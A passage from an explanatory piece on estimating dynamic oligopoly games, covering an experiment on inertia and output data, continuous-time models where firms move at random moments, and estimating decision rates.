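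Data on output can help as well. When Salz and Vespa used the students' actual output choices, their estimate of *B* for *A* = 0.05 rose from 0.07 to 0.13, which is still far from 0.6 because inertia also lowers the estimate. Researchers can also add part of the history to the state, such as whether firms have recently cut prices. They then have to decide which events to include, and in this experiment a larger state would not have improved the results much.

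Recent methods also change the timing of moves. *Identification and Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Choice Games* (Blevins, 2025) studies models in which each firm gets the chance to act at random moments, so no two firms act at once. If each of 20 firms can raise or lower its quality by one level, the next move can change the state in 40 ways, compared with 3.5 billion when firms move simultaneously. Economists have used such models to study Walmart's entry into the supermarket industry, as well as airlines, radio and banking.

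Earlier versions assumed that the rate at which firms make decisions was known. Blevins shows how to estimate this rate, even from data collected only at fixed intervals, and finds that estimating it can avoid bias in estimated costs. This might help in studying inertia, since a firm that rarely reconsiders its position can look like one that faces a high cost of change.

In these models, only one firm moves at a time and firms receive private shocks. Bhaskar and colleagues' argument for Markov behaviour requires both conditions, but it also requires nearly all the firms to have limited memory.
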